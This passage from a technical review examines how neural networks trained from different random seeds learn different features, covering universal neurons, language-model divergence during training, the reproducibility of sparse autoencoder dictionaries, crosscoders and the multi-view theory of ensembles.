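of the inputs. The first term covers inputs that only one network gets right. The second covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. With an accuracy of 90% and ten classes, d is 18.9%. The networks that Fort and colleagues trained from different seeds disagreed less than this formula allows, presumably because some images are hard for every seed.

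*Deep Ensembles*, by Fort and colleagues, is still a standard reference for how networks trained from different seeds differ. It reports high loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, but it also constructs curved paths, following earlier work, along which the loss stays low the whole way. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, summarises it as showing that different seeds reach distinct solutions separated by barriers of high loss, but those barriers lie only on the straight line. Along the curved paths, the predictions changed while the accuracy hardly did, so two seeds can end in the same connected region of good solutions and still compute different functions.

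Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights contributed more to disagreement between networks than the data order, though the data order mattered more at high learning rates. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, Jordan found practically no difference between the sources of randomness after long training, so this ranking probably doesn't hold in general.

Networks trained from different seeds differ more on images unlike their training data, where training constrains their answers less. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured how far each network's output probabilities were from the group's average. The divergence was 0.384 for networks from different seeds and 0.153 for copies from a single run. Jordan likewise found that accuracy varied more between runs on sketches than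 on ordinary photographs.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the effect of the seed with the effects of other differences between networks. They paired a standard ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy, with networks that differed from it in various ways. Most comparisons used only networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two networks classified correctly.

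This count was lowest when only the seed differed. It was higher when the training settings differed, higher again with a different architecture and then with a different training objective, and highest for networks trained on another dataset. The categories overlap somewhat, since a network trained on another dataset often had a different objective too, but the order is clear enough to show that changing the seed is the weakest of these ways to get different errors.

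They also checked whether a network was unusually confident on the images only it got right. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web, was much more confident than the ResNet-50 on the images only CLIP got right, and the ResNet-50 was much more confident than CLIP on the images only the ResNet-50 got right. CLIP did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds showed no such specialisation. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the car example, in which one network confidently recognises wheels and another headlights, but it doesn't rule out smaller differences spread over many features.

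### Neurons that recur in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did a similar search for matching neurons in language models. They used five copies of GPT2-medium, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters, each trained from a different seed. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through the copies and, for each neuron in one copy, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

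With so many neurons to choose from, some will correlate by accident. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer in the other copies, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

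Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. A neuron's best match was usually about equally good in all four other copies. Among universal neurons, the best and worst of these four matches differed by only 0.105 on average. So the models seem to share a small set of neurons that nearly every seed produces, rather than each pair sharing a different set.

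Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a simple interpretation:

- Many respond to one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron.
- Some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, and others to the position in the text.
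- Others track grammar, such as negation or plurals, or a subject, such as medicine or places in Canada.
- In the later layers, nearly all of them raise or lower the probability of a related set of next tokens. One neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect a single thing. They also tend to have large weights. Training penalised such weights in these models, so the neurons presumably reduced the loss enough to offset the penalty. Many had near duplicates in the same model. For example, GPT2-medium had 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text.

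A low share of universal neurons doesn't mean the other 98% or so of the model is unique to its seed. Gurnee and colleagues took the result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Much of the later work has instead used sparse autoencoders, small networks designed to recover features spread over many neurons.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT2-small. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% after three quarters. They counted matches separately for each pair of copies, which may be why their figures are a little higher. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. Most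 universal neurons therefore form early in training and remain universal.

Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. If so, about 94% of the neurons are nearly dispensable, which is hard to believe and needs replication. The more modest conclusion, that universal neurons matter more than their small number suggests, also fits their large weights.

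### How language models drift apart during training

*PolyPythias* made it possible to compare whole training runs by providing ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with copies of each model saved throughout training. The seed changes slightly more than the order of the examples. The software shuffles documents before joining them and cutting the result into fixed-length sequences, so two runs train on the same documents, but cut and combined differently.

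The team gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Agreement on two sets of science questions peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If four options are equally popular, a κ of 0.5 means the same answer on 62.5% of questions. That is a lot of disagreement for models with similar scores, though small models are often unsure of the answers. The early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge. The team suspects that all the models at first chose the same wrong default answer.

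Accuracy was much more stable than individual answers. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their loss. Their weights began to develop differently from the other runs' weights long before their scores dropped.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure agreement more finely. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. For two models with probabilities p and q, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

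D = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is 0 if the models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in ordinary text, and found four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
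| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the preceding text |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | To use longer context |

The models are similar in the first two phases because they start with nearly uniform predictions and then all learn the same word frequencies. They diverge when they start using context, even though they all keep improving. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 5% at step 256, and by step 2,000 one gives it 40% and the other 15%. The loss on that word has fallen from 3.0 to 0.9 in the first model and to 1.9 in the second, so both have improved while their predictions have moved apart.

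The slow return begins at about the time the models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their only evidence is that the two events coincide. The fall and the slow return also appeared in MultiBERT, a collection of models that fill in missing words, although its saved copies start too late to show the first two phases.

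Models trained from different seeds agree most on common words and on function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least on rare words. A statistical analysis that considered these properties together supported the same conclusions. On rare words, the models ended training further apart than they began, though untrained models agree only because they have learned nothing. The result still suggests that the seed matters most where the data constrain the model least. Fehlauer and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't show whether the models lack one another's features or weight the same features differently.

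### Does overlap grow with scale?

In theory, wider networks should differ less from seed to seed. Each neuron's starting weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so a wider layer is a larger sample from that distribution. In the limit of infinite width, every seed gives the same collection of starting neurons.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tested how close practical networks come to this limit. On an easy image task, wide networks gave nearly the same predictions on individual test inputs throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, their predictions were nearly the same early in training but diverged later. The variance due to the starting weights was inversely proportional to width.

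Individual neurons don't follow this trend. Brown and colleagues widened a CIFAR-10 network up to 32 times and found that the correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant. Both results can hold because two large samples of neurons can have the same overall distribution without containing closely matched pairs. If neurons point in random directions in a space of only 20 dimensions, the chance that a given pair correlates above 0.9 is roughly one in seventy million. Widening a layer from hundreds to thousands of neurons would hardly improve the odds of a close match, but it would make the layer's combined output more predictable.

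For language models, the evidence on whether larger networks differ less between seeds is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. One of their five seeds has the same number as an outlier run in *PolyPythias* at 410 million parameters, so agreement at that size may be somewhat better than they measured. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small, and raised the possibility that the share falls with size. This is doubtful because Pythia-160M is close to GPT2-small in size but has a share about as low as GPT2-medium's, so something other than size must be involved.

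Larger models have come up more often in a different debate, about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If this were true of such different models, one would expect it to be true of copies that differ only in their seed.

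The evidence for the hypothesis has become less clear since Gröger and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores. CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes scores lost most of their upward trend. Measures of shared neighbours kept theirs, so the models increasingly agree on which inputs are most alike, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

This finding may not be final, because the correction itself can remove a real trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the possible error to keeping only the highest score across many pairs of layers. Correcting that maximum can erase the growth in CKA, so whether representations converge as a whole remains open.

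*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they resembled one another mainly in how they processed the input, and much less in the later stages that lead to an answer. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, as Brown and colleagues had found for neurons in image classifiers. Some of the similarity between large models therefore comes from their common architecture rather than from learning.

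None of this replaces a direct test with large models that differ only in their seed. Such tests are rare because each additional seed requires a full training run. *PolyPythias* mentions a set of ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, but the saved copies of those models were not public when the paper was written in 2025.

### What is shared and what is not

Networks trained from different seeds most reliably share basic information about the input. *PolyPythias* trained probes on every model to read seven properties of text: part of speech, grammatical dependencies, names, references to the same thing, word meaning, sentiment and topic. The results were similar across seeds, and most of the improvement came between training steps 1,000 and 10,000 for all of them. If a property counts as a feature when a linear probe can read it, then all seeds learn features for these properties.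 The test can't find features that only one seed has learned, though, because researchers have to choose the properties in advance.

Networks trained from different seeds also have similar populations of neurons, even when the individual neurons differ. Li and colleagues found that average activation varied widely among the neurons of one network, but its distribution was almost identical in the others. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens became more common from about the middle of the model onwards, until neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them near the very end. Less than 2% of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies, yet the mix of these neurons in each layer was nearly the same.

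Networks trained from different seeds differ in how they spread features over their neurons and in what they predict for rare or unfamiliar inputs. It is harder to say how often a network trained from one seed has a useful feature that no linear readout can find in a network trained from another. Neither matching neurons nor comparing predictions can answer this.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They joined the final representations of two networks, selected the least correlated features first, and counted how many a linear classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy on ImageNet. When the networks differed only in their seed, the classifier needed 2,304 features on average, more than the 2,048 in a single ResNet-50. When the networks were trained on different datasets, it needed only 512, no doubt partly because some of those networks had learned from far more data.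 A second seed thus seems to add little new for this task. The number is only a rough guide, since they selected features for being unusual, whether or not they were useful. One network could also lack a feature that helps with only a few unusual photographs, with almost no effect on the total.

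## Do the tools that list a network's features give the same list twice?

A linear probe finds only the features a researcher thinks to look for, so probes are poorly suited to discovering what one network has learned and another has missed. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove this limit by producing a list of features from a network's activations without anyone choosing them in advance. But two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same network often produce substantially different lists.

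### How the lists are made and compared

A sparse autoencoder learns to copy a layer's activations while using only a few of its own components at a time. From a list of activations h it computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where ĥ is the copy. The list z is usually many times longer than h, but the nonlinear function σ sets most of it to zero. Each number in z belongs to one entry of the dictionary. An entry has an encoder direction (a row of W₁), which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction (a column of W₂), which it adds to the copy when active. Training minimises

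‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z),

where R is a penalty that keeps most of z at zero. The older ReLU version penalises the sum of the numbers in z. The TopK version needs no such penalty, because it keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mostly used TopK dictionaries with 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active on each token. Researchers label an entry by reading the text that activates it.

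Two dictionaries may contain the same entries in a different order, so a comparison has to match them first. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two directions u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually then pair the entries one to one, as in the matching of neurons, and count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. That is well above chance, since unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly at right angles. Gerasimov and colleagues instead let several entries share a partner, which gave almost the same set of matches.

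The dictionary's seed is separate from the network's seed. The seed studies described below train several dictionaries on one fixed network, and some show every dictionary the same data in the same order. The network's features are therefore identical each time, so any mismatch comes from the tool. This comparison serves as a control for studies of different networks. If dictionaries from two networks match on 40% of their entries, but two dictionaries from one network match on only 42%, the 40% result is hardly evidence that the networks differ.

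### How many entries recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia-160M. They counted an entry as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same entry in the other dictionary. By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

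Small dictionaries are much more reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of only 15 entries to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, and 93.3% of the entries matched across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied a model that turns whole texts into lists of numbers, and found that the share of entries that matched fell from 91.8% with 512 entries to 54.5% with 32,768.

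| Study | Entries in each dictionary | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in network, training and matching rule, so only the general trend is meaningful. Larger dictionaries can find more reproducible entries even when the share falls. In Peng and colleagues' data, the number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856.

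The type of dictionary also matters. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU dictionaries than with TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each entry reappears in another dictionary. The average was about 0.75, but few entries were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. For a ReLU dictionary of similar sparsity, these figures were 81% and 0.3%. However, the ReLU dictionary described the layer less completely, explaining 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89% for TopK.

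Allowing more entries to be active at once makes TopK dictionaries less reproducible. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries at each setting on Pythia-70M. About 64% of entries recurred in all three when 64 could be active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The layer has 512 neurons, so 256 active entries leave many ways to reconstruct its activity equally well. In that setting, most entries were almost never active. Longer training reduces the unstable share of entries, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that this share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

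### Entries that are neurons in disguise

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few entries at a time, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input instead of copying a layer's activations. Researchers can therefore compare its entries directly with the neurons those entries replace.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one block of Gemma 3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters. When each transcoder's dictionary had about 32,000 entries, 9,800 of them recurred in the other transcoder. When each had a million entries, only 22,000 recurred, or about 2%.

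Many of the recurring entries were copies of single neurons, meaning that each entry's two directions were both close to those of the same neuron. These copies made up 78% of the recurring entries in the smallest transcoder and 48% in the largest. For comparison, the block has 20,480 neuron directions, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Entries that weren't copies of neurons often stayed close to where they started. In a TopK transcoder of about 262,000 entries, the median similarity between an entry's trained and starting encoder directions was near 0 for the neuron copies and 0.48 for the rest. Unrelated directions would score about 0, so the rest still partly reflected their random start. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the directions of real neurons instead, the share of entries with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose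 from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The same block can thus have very different dictionaries that fit it about equally well. This dependence on the start may come partly from the training method, because in another type of transcoder most of the active entries moved away from their starting directions.

An entry that appears in every dictionary of one network may still be missing from a network trained with a different seed. Few individual neurons recur across network seeds, so if a dictionary reliably recovers a network's neurons, many of the directions it recovers will be specific to that network.

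### A larger stock of features, or arbitrary cuts?

One explanation for the unstable entries is that a network has many more features than a dictionary has entries. Each dictionary then contains the common features and a different sample of the rare ones. Peng and colleagues turn this idea into a theory. They assume that the activations are sums of a few "atomic" features, each with its own direction, and prove that a sufficiently well-fitted dictionary of m entries must contain feature i if

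pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer features, so T(m) falls and rarer features meet the condition. The proof also requires the right sparsity and features that don't always occur together. The guarantee may cover only a small fraction of a large dictionary.

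The theory predicts that the entries of a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. In one of the two models tested, 72.6% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the median share was 1%. So much agreement between dictionaries would be hard to explain if they divided the activations arbitrarily.

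Alternatively, some regions of activation space may have no natural division into entries. Suppose a network represents hue as a position on a circle, and a dictionary has three entries for it, 120 degrees apart. Trained from one seed, the dictionary might have entries at red, green and blue; trained from another, it might have them at yellow, cyan and magenta. The closest entries in the two dictionaries are then 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. Yet both dictionaries cover the same circle in the same network, so the mismatch doesn't reflect a difference in which hues the network represents.

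Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty had independent directions, and dictionaries from different seeds found them almost every time. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and their entries reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2, the unstable entries were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and their main directions were similar across seeds. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case, because the unstable entries still spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two subspaces that large must overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries from their directions in one dictionary worked nearly as well on another, which is stronger evidence and suggests that different seeds produce unstable entries in the same regions.

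The evidence is mixed on whether rare features are the whole explanation. If they were, how often an entry is active should predict well whether it recurs. In the larger dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, common entries were much more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues, however, found that frequency was only a weak predictor. Given one stable and one unstable entry, ranking by frequency put the stable one higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A better predictor, at 82%, was how closely an entry's direction was surrounded by others in its own dictionary.

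Crowded entries recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would leave more freedom to choose directions. Some entries in crowded regions may match only by accident. If the circle of hues had six entries instead of three, every entry in one dictionary would be within 30 degrees of an entry in the other, a similarity of at least 0.87, and would find a match by accident. But such accidental partners would respond to somewhat different hues. Lim and colleagues found that matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation. Most stable entries therefore seem to be the same feature found twice.

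We can use Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries to estimate how large the stock of rare features would have to be. Suppose some entries recur in every dictionary and the rest all have the same chance p of recurring in any other dictionary. If q is the share of these rarer entries, then q(1 − p) = 0.58, the share of entries without a match in one other dictionary, and q(1 − p)⁸ = 0.35, the share without a match in any of the other eight. The solution is p ≈ 0.07 and q ≈ 0.62. Each dictionary would then contain about 20,000 rarer features from a stock of nearly 300,000, in a layer with 768 outputs. A stock that large is possible, but Paulo and Belrose found that the share of entries unique to one dictionary seemed to be levelling off above zero, which is difficult to reconcile with repeated sampling from any finite stock.

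Many of the unstable entries make sense to people, but this is weak evidence that they reflect something the network learned. One unmatched entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and many of those entries received good descriptions too. Stability was a better guide to what the network had learned, since the stable share was far smaller in the untrained network.

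Unstable entries also matter less to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones' lower activity, and removing them still changed next-token predictions much less. Unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

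They then pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary copied the activations about as well as an ordinary one. But during that training, some entries moved towards directions that rarely recur, so those directions must help somewhat with copying.

The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Most of the entries that recur reflect features the network learned in training. Some of the others probably reflect real but rare features, while many seem to reflect one of several equally good ways to divide a region that every dictionary covers. Nobody has measured what share of the entries falls into each group.

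### What a missing entry shows about the network

A feature that is missing from a dictionary may still be in the network. Before any top-k selection, a dictionary entry's activation is a weighted sum of the layer's activations passed through a simple nonlinear function, so the entry is very close to a linear probe. If only one of two dictionaries contains an entry, a researcher can still apply that entry's encoder to the network and read the same signal.

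For the same reason, comparing two separately trained dictionaries can't show that one network lacks a feature the other has. A safer test is to record the activations of an entry in the first network's dictionary on many inputs, then train a linear probe to predict them from the second network's activations on the same inputs. If the probe succeeds, the second network has the feature, even if its own dictionary doesn't list it.

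A match isn't proof of sameness either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed an entry's contribution from an image network, separately removed the contribution of its partner in another dictionary, and compared the changes in the output. The two changes counted as equivalent if

Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25,

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes and the sums run over a set of images. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed in three settings. No pair passed in two of the controls, one with dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed random and one with shuffled partners. The matched pairs included poor matches, but the usual threshold of 0.7 would not have been strict enough. At the layer where the entries act, the same error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the activations agree and r is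 their relative size. Even with perfectly agreeing activations, a pair with c = 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51. To reach 0.25, c must be at least 0.87.

### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by training one dictionary on two networks at once. For the activations h₁ and h₂ of the two networks on the same input, it computes a single list

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b),

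where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs each network's activations from z with a separate decoder. If entry i has decoder directions u in the first network and v in the second, the ratio

‖v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

is near 0.5 for a shared entry and near 0 or 1 for an entry that belongs to only one network. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to track features through training, but they compared copies saved during a single run, not runs with different seeds.

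*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied a sparse crosscoder to two language models trained independently from scratch. One used all its weights for every token, while the other, a mixture-of-experts model, used only some of them. Of about 23,000 entries, 82% were shared, 14% belonged only to the first model and 4% only to the second. These figures depend on the chosen cutoffs, because the ratios did not fall into clear groups. According to the study, the standard training objective also exaggerates sharing when the two models' activations are very different.

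In the car example, if one network represents wheels and the other headlights, and most photographs show both, the crosscoder can use a single entry for wheels in the first network and headlights in the second. This saves an entry, but it counts two different features as one shared feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to reduce this bias by reserving a tenth of the dictionary for shared features, which leaves more room for exclusive features in the rest of it.

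Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, where a shared feature looks exclusive. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes, notes that a penalty on activations can cause this by shrinking the shared feature unevenly. It therefore trains a second crosscoder as a null comparison and requires the real one to find at least twice as many exclusive features.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and the activations of its entries correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of entries matched across separate dictionaries after training. Much of the apparent disagreement between separate dictionaries may therefore come from training them separately. But joint training favours agreement, because each model's entries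 must also help to reconstruct the other models' activations. The 3.4% shortfall in explained variance could also come from features that only one model has and the shared dictionary misses.

None of these crosscoder and shared-dictionary studies compares networks that differ only in their seed. The *PolyPythias* models would suit such a test, since they share a design, a training set and a token vocabulary.

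## Why does the random seed decide which features are learned?

The most fully worked-out answer is the multi-view theory of Allen-Zhu and Li. They argue that the random starting weights make the network respond slightly more strongly to one view of a class than to the others. Training enlarges this difference until the network classifies most examples by that view alone. Those examples then almost stop changing the weights, before the network has learned the other views. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens in a simple network trained on artificial data. How far the theory explains real networks is much less certain.

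### The toy case

The theory starts from the toy case described earlier, in which eighty of every hundred car photographs show both wheels and headlights, ten show only wheels and ten show only headlights. The full version adds a second class, say cats, with two views of its own and the same 80/10/10 split. Each photograph also contains one view of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. Allen-Zhu and Li call photographs that show both views of their own class multi-view data and the rest single-view data.

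Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns one view of each class. If it learns wheels for the car class, it then classifies ninety of the hundred car photographs correctly, namely the eighty with both views and the ten with only wheels.

These ninety photographs then lose nearly all their influence on the weights. Take a neuron that adds to the network's score for "car". A single car photograph changes the neuron's incoming weights in proportion to

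(1 − p) σ′(z) x,

where p is the probability the network gives to "car", x is the part of the photograph that the neuron receives, z is the neuron's weighted sum of x, and σ′ is the slope of its nonlinear function. At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.5, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Eighty of the ninety photographs show headlights clearly, but the network already recognises them by their wheels, so they hardly push it to learn headlights.

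In the second stage, the network has to deal with the ten photographs that show only headlights. It memorises them, for instance by using the random noise in each one. Every photograph has different noise, so this doesn't help with new photographs. The network ends with a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 90%. (With only two classes, it would also guess some of the missed photographs correctly, but with many classes such luck would be rare.)

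### How a small lead becomes decisive

The first stage ends with one view far ahead, even though both start almost level. The reason is the shape of the nonlinear function that Allen-Zhu and Li chose:

- σ(z) = 0 if z is negative,
- σ(z) = z⁴/(4ϱ³) if z is between 0 and a small threshold ϱ,
- σ(z) = z − ¾ϱ if z is above the threshold.

Above the threshold, this activation function is nearly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Below it, the slope is z³/ϱ³, so a neuron that responds weakly to a view also learns it very slowly.

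Let w be the overlap between a neuron's weights and a view, which is the neuron's weighted sum when the view appears at full strength. Early in training 1 − p is roughly constant, so w grows approximately as

dw/dt = c w³,

where c is a constant. The solution is

w(t) = w₀ / √(1 − 2c w₀² t),

where w₀ is the starting value. It becomes infinite at t = 1/(2c w₀²). Suppose the overlap with wheels starts at 1.1 and the overlap with headlights at 1. When the first becomes infinite, the second has reached only 1/√(1 − 1/1.21), or about 2.4. With a lead of 1% instead of 10%, it would have reached 7.1, and with a lead of 50%, 1.3.

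Real overlaps don't become infinite, because the slope stops rising once w passes the threshold, and soon afterwards 1 − p begins to fall. By then, the leading view is far ahead. The proof in the paper's appendix has the same growth law: in each step, the largest overlap between a class's neurons and its views increases in proportion to σ′ of that overlap, and so to its cube below the threshold. In the formal setting, overlaps start at around 1/√k, where k is the number of classes, and the threshold shrinks much more slowly as k grows. With enough classes, the leading view's overlap must therefore grow many-fold before its growth slows, and the proof shows that the other view stays near its random starting level throughout.

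If σ(z) were proportional to z² instead of z⁴, overlaps would grow in proportion to themselves, and a 10% lead would stay at 10%. With a plain ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, both overlaps would grow at the same constant rate, and the relative lead would shrink. The theorems therefore require a power of at least three. Most practical networks have no such power in their nonlinear functions, but depth could have the same effect. If a signal passes through a chain of four weights, each of size w, it is multiplied by w⁴, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to w³. A deep network with a separate chain for each view would follow the same equation, although the proof doesn't cover this case.

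A large lead for wheels does not by itself stop the network from eventually learning headlights. After the network has learned wheels, ten of the ninety photographs with headlights still push it to learn them, so its overlap with headlights grows at a ninth of the earlier rate. In the simplified equation, this overlap would catch up after about 1.9 times the length of the first stage. The network misses headlights only if it memorises the ten photographs before then. The formal version of the theory makes this much more likely by assuming that single-view examples are rare. If only one in a thousand examples is single-view, the rate falls by a factor of about 2,000 instead of nine.

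### The formal setting and the two theorems

The formal data have a large number k of classes. Each input consists of k² patches, and each patch is a long list of numbers. Every class has two views, and each view is a direction at right angles to all the others. Most inputs show both views of their own class with a total strength of at least 1, and a few views of other classes with a strength of at most 0.4. A share µ of the inputs is single-view, meaning that they show one of their class's two views, chosen at random, at full strength and the other more faintly.

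All patches also contain noise and faint traces of many views. The traces can add up across patches to more than the real signal, which makes a linear classifier fail. The nonlinear function prevents this by shrinking weak inputs far more than strong ones.

The network has one layer of trained neurons, with m neurons for each class. Its score for a class is the sum of those neurons' activations over all patches. Two neurons per class, one for each view, would be enough to classify the data. The first theorem covers networks with far more neurons, up to k per class, so a lack of neurons is not why they miss views. According to Microsoft Research, they miss views because too few unlearned examples remain after the first stage to teach the other views.

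Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training a single network almost certainly ends with every training example classified correctly and a test error between 0.49µ and 0.51µ, where µ is the fraction of inputs that are single-view. For nearly every class, the network learns one view and misses the other, so it misclassifies about half of the single-view inputs.

By their second theorem, a large enough ensemble of such networks, trained from independent starting weights, almost certainly has a test error of at most 0.001µ. The number of networks needed grows very slowly with the number of classes k, like a power of log k.

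Only the second theorem depends on networks with different seeds learning different views. If every network learned wheels and missed headlights, each would fail on half of the single-view inputs, and the first theorem would still hold. But they would all fail on the same inputs, so averaging their outputs would not improve accuracy.

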